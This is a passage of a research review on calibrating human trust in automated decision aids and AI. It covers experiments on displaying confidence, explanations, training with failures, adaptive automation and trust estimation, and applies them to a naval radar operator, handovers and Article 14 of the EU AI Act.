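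The form of the display also seems to matter. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises a Canadian defence project that included three experiments on such aids. In the third, participants' sensitivity was higher with a graphic that visibly degraded as reliability fell. Participants also relied on the aid more appropriately when its reliability was shown together with its answer instead of separately.

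Pilots have benefited from seeing an aid's confidence change as they fly. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 instructor pilots a neural-network aid that detected ice on the aircraft and advised on it. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw its continually updated confidence.

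Pilots given updates on the aid's confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, which matters because ice on the wings and ice on the tail can require opposite responses. This evidence is better than most in the field because the participants were professionals and a stall is a bad outcome regardless of the pilot's opinion of the aid. But the benefit depends on the aid's confidence falling when the aid is likely to be wrong, which may not happen under jamming or deception.

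### Showing why the aid might be wrong

People can also judge an answer from facts about its data, even if the aid can't estimate its own confidence. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of a search for targets in aerial images. For each image, the user chose between an automated assistant, which pointed towards the target at once but was right 70% of the time, and a human commander, who was always right but took five seconds.

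The assistant failed whenever its data were more than 24 hours old or came from a single sensor. When users saw only one of these facts, about 48% of their decisions to reject the assistant were right, compared with 81% when they saw both. Rejecting it at random would be right 30% of the time. Decisions to accept it improved much less, from 77–79% right to 82%.

Lebiere and colleagues simulated these users with a model of how people learn from remembered cases. They built the model using data from 16 real participants and ran it 20 times for each display. The two facts, when shown together, also predicted the assistant's failures perfectly, and few real aids fail so predictably. Still, the facts resemble information that a radar operator could easily see, such as the date of the emitter library and the number of receivers that picked up the signal.

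The model also suggests that an enemy who can disrupt an aid only a few times might do more damage by starting early, because the crew could go on avoiding the aid after it was working again. Users who saw one fact chose the commander 40% of the time when occasional sabotage made the assistant fail at random moments, and 49% of the time when the same amount of sabotage came in the first third of the session.

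### Learning to correct the aid's confidence

An aid that overstates its confidence can still be useful if people learn how much to discount it. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested how quickly 200 people could learn this. Participants briefly saw moving dots, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the AI was right and were immediately shown whether it was. Each colour had the same number of dots, so only the AI's stated confidence could help them judge.

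The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence was too high in one group, too low in another, and reversed in a third, where the AI was more likely to be right when it was less confident.

| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

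People in every group got better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones (their d′ increased), rather than just becoming more suspicious. With the overconfident AI, they initially mistook 62% of its wrong answers for right ones. By the end they mistook only 19%, while recognising 92% of its right answers.

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with two quantities. One is baseline trust, *b*, and the other is sensitivity to the AI's confidence, *w*. If the AI states confidence *c*, the person believes it is right with probability *v*:

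log(*v* ÷ (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*))

After each trial, the person compares *v* with what happened (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) and adjusts both *v* and *w* by a fraction of the difference. The step for *w* also depends on how extreme the stated confidence was.

A person who starts with *b* = 0.62 and *w* = 0.5, close to the estimated averages, believes that an answer the AI gives with 90% confidence has an 85% chance of being right. If the answer is wrong, *b* falls to 0.23 and *w* to 0.41 at the average learning rates for the overconfident AI. The person then believes that the next answer given with 90% confidence has about a 75% chance of being right. After 50 trials, the average *b* for this AI was −1.9. At that value, a person believes that an answer given with 50% confidence has only a 13% chance of being right, compared with 65% at the start.

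Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of people failed to learn, against fewer than 15% in each of the others. Like everyone else, they had started by assuming that higher confidence is better, but they barely revised that assumption. An enemy who imitates a well-known radar creates a similar reversal, because the closest match in the library may then be the wrong one.

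The experiment made learning unusually easy. The AI's confidence was informative enough for a perfect observer to be right 97% of the time, participants learned the correct answer immediately, and the AI never changed. If an aid became overconfident only when jamming started, its operator would have to learn a new correction during the attack, probably without finding out which labels were wrong.

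### Confidence in parts of an answer

A chatbot's answer contains many claims, so a single score for the whole answer could hide a doubtful claim. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether more detail about uncertainty helps. They asked 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions and showed them an AI's answer to each. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could also follow links or search the web.

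| Uncertainty shown | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| A score for each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shading on each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

No display significantly improved accuracy. Shading the uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often, by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. A model can give "doctor" and "physician" similar probabilities with no uncertainty about the medical facts, so uncertainty about a word is often a poor indicator of uncertainty about a fact.

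When people saw a score for each reasoning step, they instead clicked fewer links and searched the web on about 25% of questions, compared with 34% when they saw no uncertainty information. They also became less confident in their own answers. They seem to have used the scores in place of outside evidence, although the scores came from the same AI that answered the questions.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that overconfident scores may explain the lack of improvement. They used a different method to calculate uncertainty at each level of detail, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of detail. Participants also saw only eight answers, which gave them little chance to learn how reliable the scores were. Unlike the pilots and the people judging dots, these participants may not have had useful confidence information to learn from.

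### Explanations

An explanation is useful if it helps people spot a wrong answer, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews or answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People and AI together could do better than either alone, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. It also made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

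This fits the mixed results on explanations described earlier. The AI usually explains the answer it has chosen, so readers see the case for that answer and have to think of the case against it themselves.

Explanations can work better when they make an answer easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments with 731 people, mostly on solving mazes with an AI's help. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they saved enough effort. Highlighting a path through a difficult maze saves effort because people can easily see whether it crosses a wall.

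The explanation "hostile because the pulse pattern matches a fighter" gives the radar operator little she can check. A display of every matching library entry would give her evidence to check before she accepts or rejects a label, though she might accept either more or fewer labels as a result.

### Making people think first

Even a good explanation doesn't help people who accept the answer before reading it. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of preventing this. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to reduce the carbohydrates while keeping the flavour. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, some had to ask for it, and some had to wait for it.

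These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing only the advice and an explanation, but they didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, so the people who most need these designs may benefit least from them.

Deciding before seeing advice doesn't necessarily make people better at judging it. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion, and they found the AI less useful. Recording the first answer didn't make them take longer overall.

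Answering first seemed to serve Gor and colleagues' quiz teams better, but they also had experience and continual feedback.

If the operator of a busy console had to think for 30 seconds about each of 180 labels an hour, she would need 90 minutes for every hour's labels. If the rule covered only "hostile" labels, and there were five of those an hour, she would need two and a half minutes. A navy could also have her classify a small random sample of tracks before the label appears. This would keep her in practice and supply the unaided answers needed to measure her reliance properly.

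### Practising with failures

Experiencing an aid's failures seems to work better than being warned about them. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, half of them saw the aid make a few wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it could fail. The first group later checked more of the information needed to verify a diagnosis.

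Participants still didn't check everything they should have. Those who checked least were most at risk of following a wrong diagnosis, but some people skipped checks without making that mistake.

The protection may also cover only the kind of failure people have practised. Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) trained each of 45 people with an aid that either was fully reliable, sometimes missed faults or sometimes misdiagnosed them. A week later, everyone faced both kinds of failure. People who had trained with missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis. They had learned that the aid could miss a fault, but apparently assumed that it would be right about any fault it did report.

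The differences in trust that training produced also disappeared during the test. The effect of a single course may therefore wear off once the crew starts using a normally reliable aid.

Crews therefore need practice with false labels, missed threats and out-of-date IFF replies, and with the aid switched off. Instructors can't anticipate every deception, but they can vary the failures enough that crews don't learn to look for only one kind.

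### Feedback on each component

If several machines work together, people need to learn which one is failing. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which about 160 people each supervised four drones that identified targets. In some versions all four drones were always right, and in others one was right only 70% of the time. Half the participants knew how accurate each drone was.

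This information generally reduced unnecessary checking, and improved accuracy when one drone was faulty. But people who knew which drone was faulty still generalised somewhat to the other three, checking them more often than people whose four drones were all perfect, even though those three were perfect too. In later work, feedback combined with training on realistic scenarios produced the best checking rates and response times.

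Regular feedback on radar labels is hard to provide, but airport security has a partial solution. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and shows the screener immediately afterwards whether she found them. A navy could do the same in simulators or with replayed recordings. Inserting test targets on a live console would be dangerous, because an operator might mistake a real missile for a test or fire at a simulated one.

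### Machines that adapt to the operator

A system can adapt to the operator's state instead of giving everyone the same display. It needs a measure of that state and a rule for responding to it. For instance, if the operator has accepted 40 labels without opening one, the system might hide the next label until she has looked at the track. If referred tracks are piling up, it might take over the easy ones.

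Temporarily returning a task to people can also help them notice when automation fails. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people monitor an automated engine display while doing two other flight tasks. During the first 40 minutes, they noticed few of the automation's failures. The researchers then had some of them do the engine task by hand for ten minutes before automating it again. Those people noticed significantly more failures afterwards.

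There was no clear difference between giving the task back to everyone in the group at a set time and giving it back only to those who had been monitoring badly. This is useful for a navy, because a timetable is much easier to build than a system that judges each operator. But the timetable would have to avoid busy periods, when handing work back could do harm. In the submarine simulations described earlier, switching automation on and off as task demands changed reduced awareness without clearly improving performance.

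Estimating trust is harder than estimating workload. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate it from physiological signals and behaviour. Twelve people supervised a simulated system that looked for troop movements in satellite data. They wore sensors that measured heart activity, breathing, sweat, eye movements, and the brain's electrical activity and blood oxygen. They rated their trust on a sliding scale every 45 seconds.

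The model combined the sensor data with personal information and records of what people clicked. It predicted trust ratings in trials it had not seen with a Q² of 0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Its typical error was about 13% of the scale. That is accurate enough to follow many of the changes in trust, but the model did worst with the people whose trust changed most sharply, who are probably the ones a supervisor would want to watch.

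The result is some way from a usable system:

- The model had seen other trials by the same 12 people, and did worse when it had to predict someone new. Part of its success may have come from learning who usually gives high ratings.
- It used about 320 predictors on average, fitted to 1,920 ratings, so some of the relationships may be accidental.
- The calculations took place after the sessions, not while people worked.
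- Nobody would wear all six sensors through a watch at sea. Rindfuss and colleagues hope that one or two would be enough.

Even a perfect estimate of an operator's trust would not show whether the trust was justified. The system would also need an accurate estimate of its own current reliability, which it could display directly. Without one, it could push a properly sceptical operator towards a wrong label.

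de Visser and colleagues propose that machines should lower people's expectations when they trust too much and repair trust when they trust too little. The goal is a match with how trustworthy the machine is. But an apology or a friendlier tone can restore trust without making the next answer any better, and a supplier paid for use has more reason to repair trust than to dampen it. A navy testing such a system should therefore look at whether operators reject more wrong labels without rejecting more right ones. A higher trust rating would be no evidence that it worked.

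### Handovers and the power to refuse

Someone on the ship already knows some of the information operators need. If anyone on the *Gettysburg* knew that IFF was failing, they could have warned the others in one sentence at the change of watch not to infer much from a missing reply.

A useful handover would give the date of the emitter library, list any failed receivers and describe the labels that turned out wrong during the last watch. Hospitals provide some evidence that structured handovers prevent mistakes. Starmer and colleagues reported in 2014 that medical errors on children's wards in nine hospitals fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions after doctors adopted a standard handover. The study had no control group, and its handovers covered patients rather than equipment faults.

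Operators also need the authority to refuse a label and enough time to use it, which the Patriot crew in Kuwait lacked. Commanders can provide time by limiting how many tracks each person handles, or by making it normal to call another ship about a doubtful label. If commanders investigate only the correct labels that an operator rejected, she will learn to accept everything, so they also need to investigate the wrong labels she accepted.

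Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard that output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware that they may over-rely on the output, a tendency the article calls automation bias. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

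These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it wouldn't protect the radar operator.

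Awareness is the weakest of Article 14's requirements. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, people who had only been told that their aid could fail knew about the problem but checked less than those who had seen it fail. The power to disregard an answer will do more good, if employers also provide the time and information to use it. The Act requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but a regulator can confirm far more easily that someone attended a course than that they can recognise a wrong answer.

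### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Effect | Cost | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating overall reliability | Better threshold, but no help in spotting a particular error | Very little | One experiment with 24 people |
| Continually updated confidence | Fewer stalls and better estimates of accuracy | Display space, and false reassurance if the confidence is wrong | One simulator experiment with 30 professional pilots |
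| Showing data age and number of sensors | Better decisions about when to reject the aid | Someone must know what makes the aid fail | Simulated users, based on 16 people |
| Confidence for each step or word | No gain in accuracy, with less checking or more agreement | Search for outside evidence may decline | One experiment with 192 people and one AI model |
| Explanations | Often more acceptance of right and wrong answers alike, but useful if they make checking easy | Reading time | Many experiments, mostly online and brief |
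| Deciding first or waiting | Less over-reliance, sometimes with less use of good advice | Time and lower satisfaction | One online experiment and one with 19 professionals |
| Practice with failures | More checking, perhaps only for the failures practised | Training time, with repeats | Two simulator experiments, with 24 and 45 people |
| Immediate feedback | Much better at telling right answers from wrong | Someone must establish the truth quickly | One experiment with 200 people on an artificial task, and similar results in quizzes and puzzles |
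| Returning a task to the person for a while | More failures noticed afterwards | Extra work during that time | One laboratory experiment, with less favourable results in a submarine simulation |
| Estimating trust from the body | No demonstrated effect on decisions | Sensors, privacy and the risk of manipulation | One model tested on 12 people |
| Fault handovers and authority to refuse | Probably fewer errors from known faults | Staff time and slower decisions | Accident reports, and a hospital study of a different kind of handover |
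| Article 14 | Unknown | Design, staffing and compliance | None until the duties begin |
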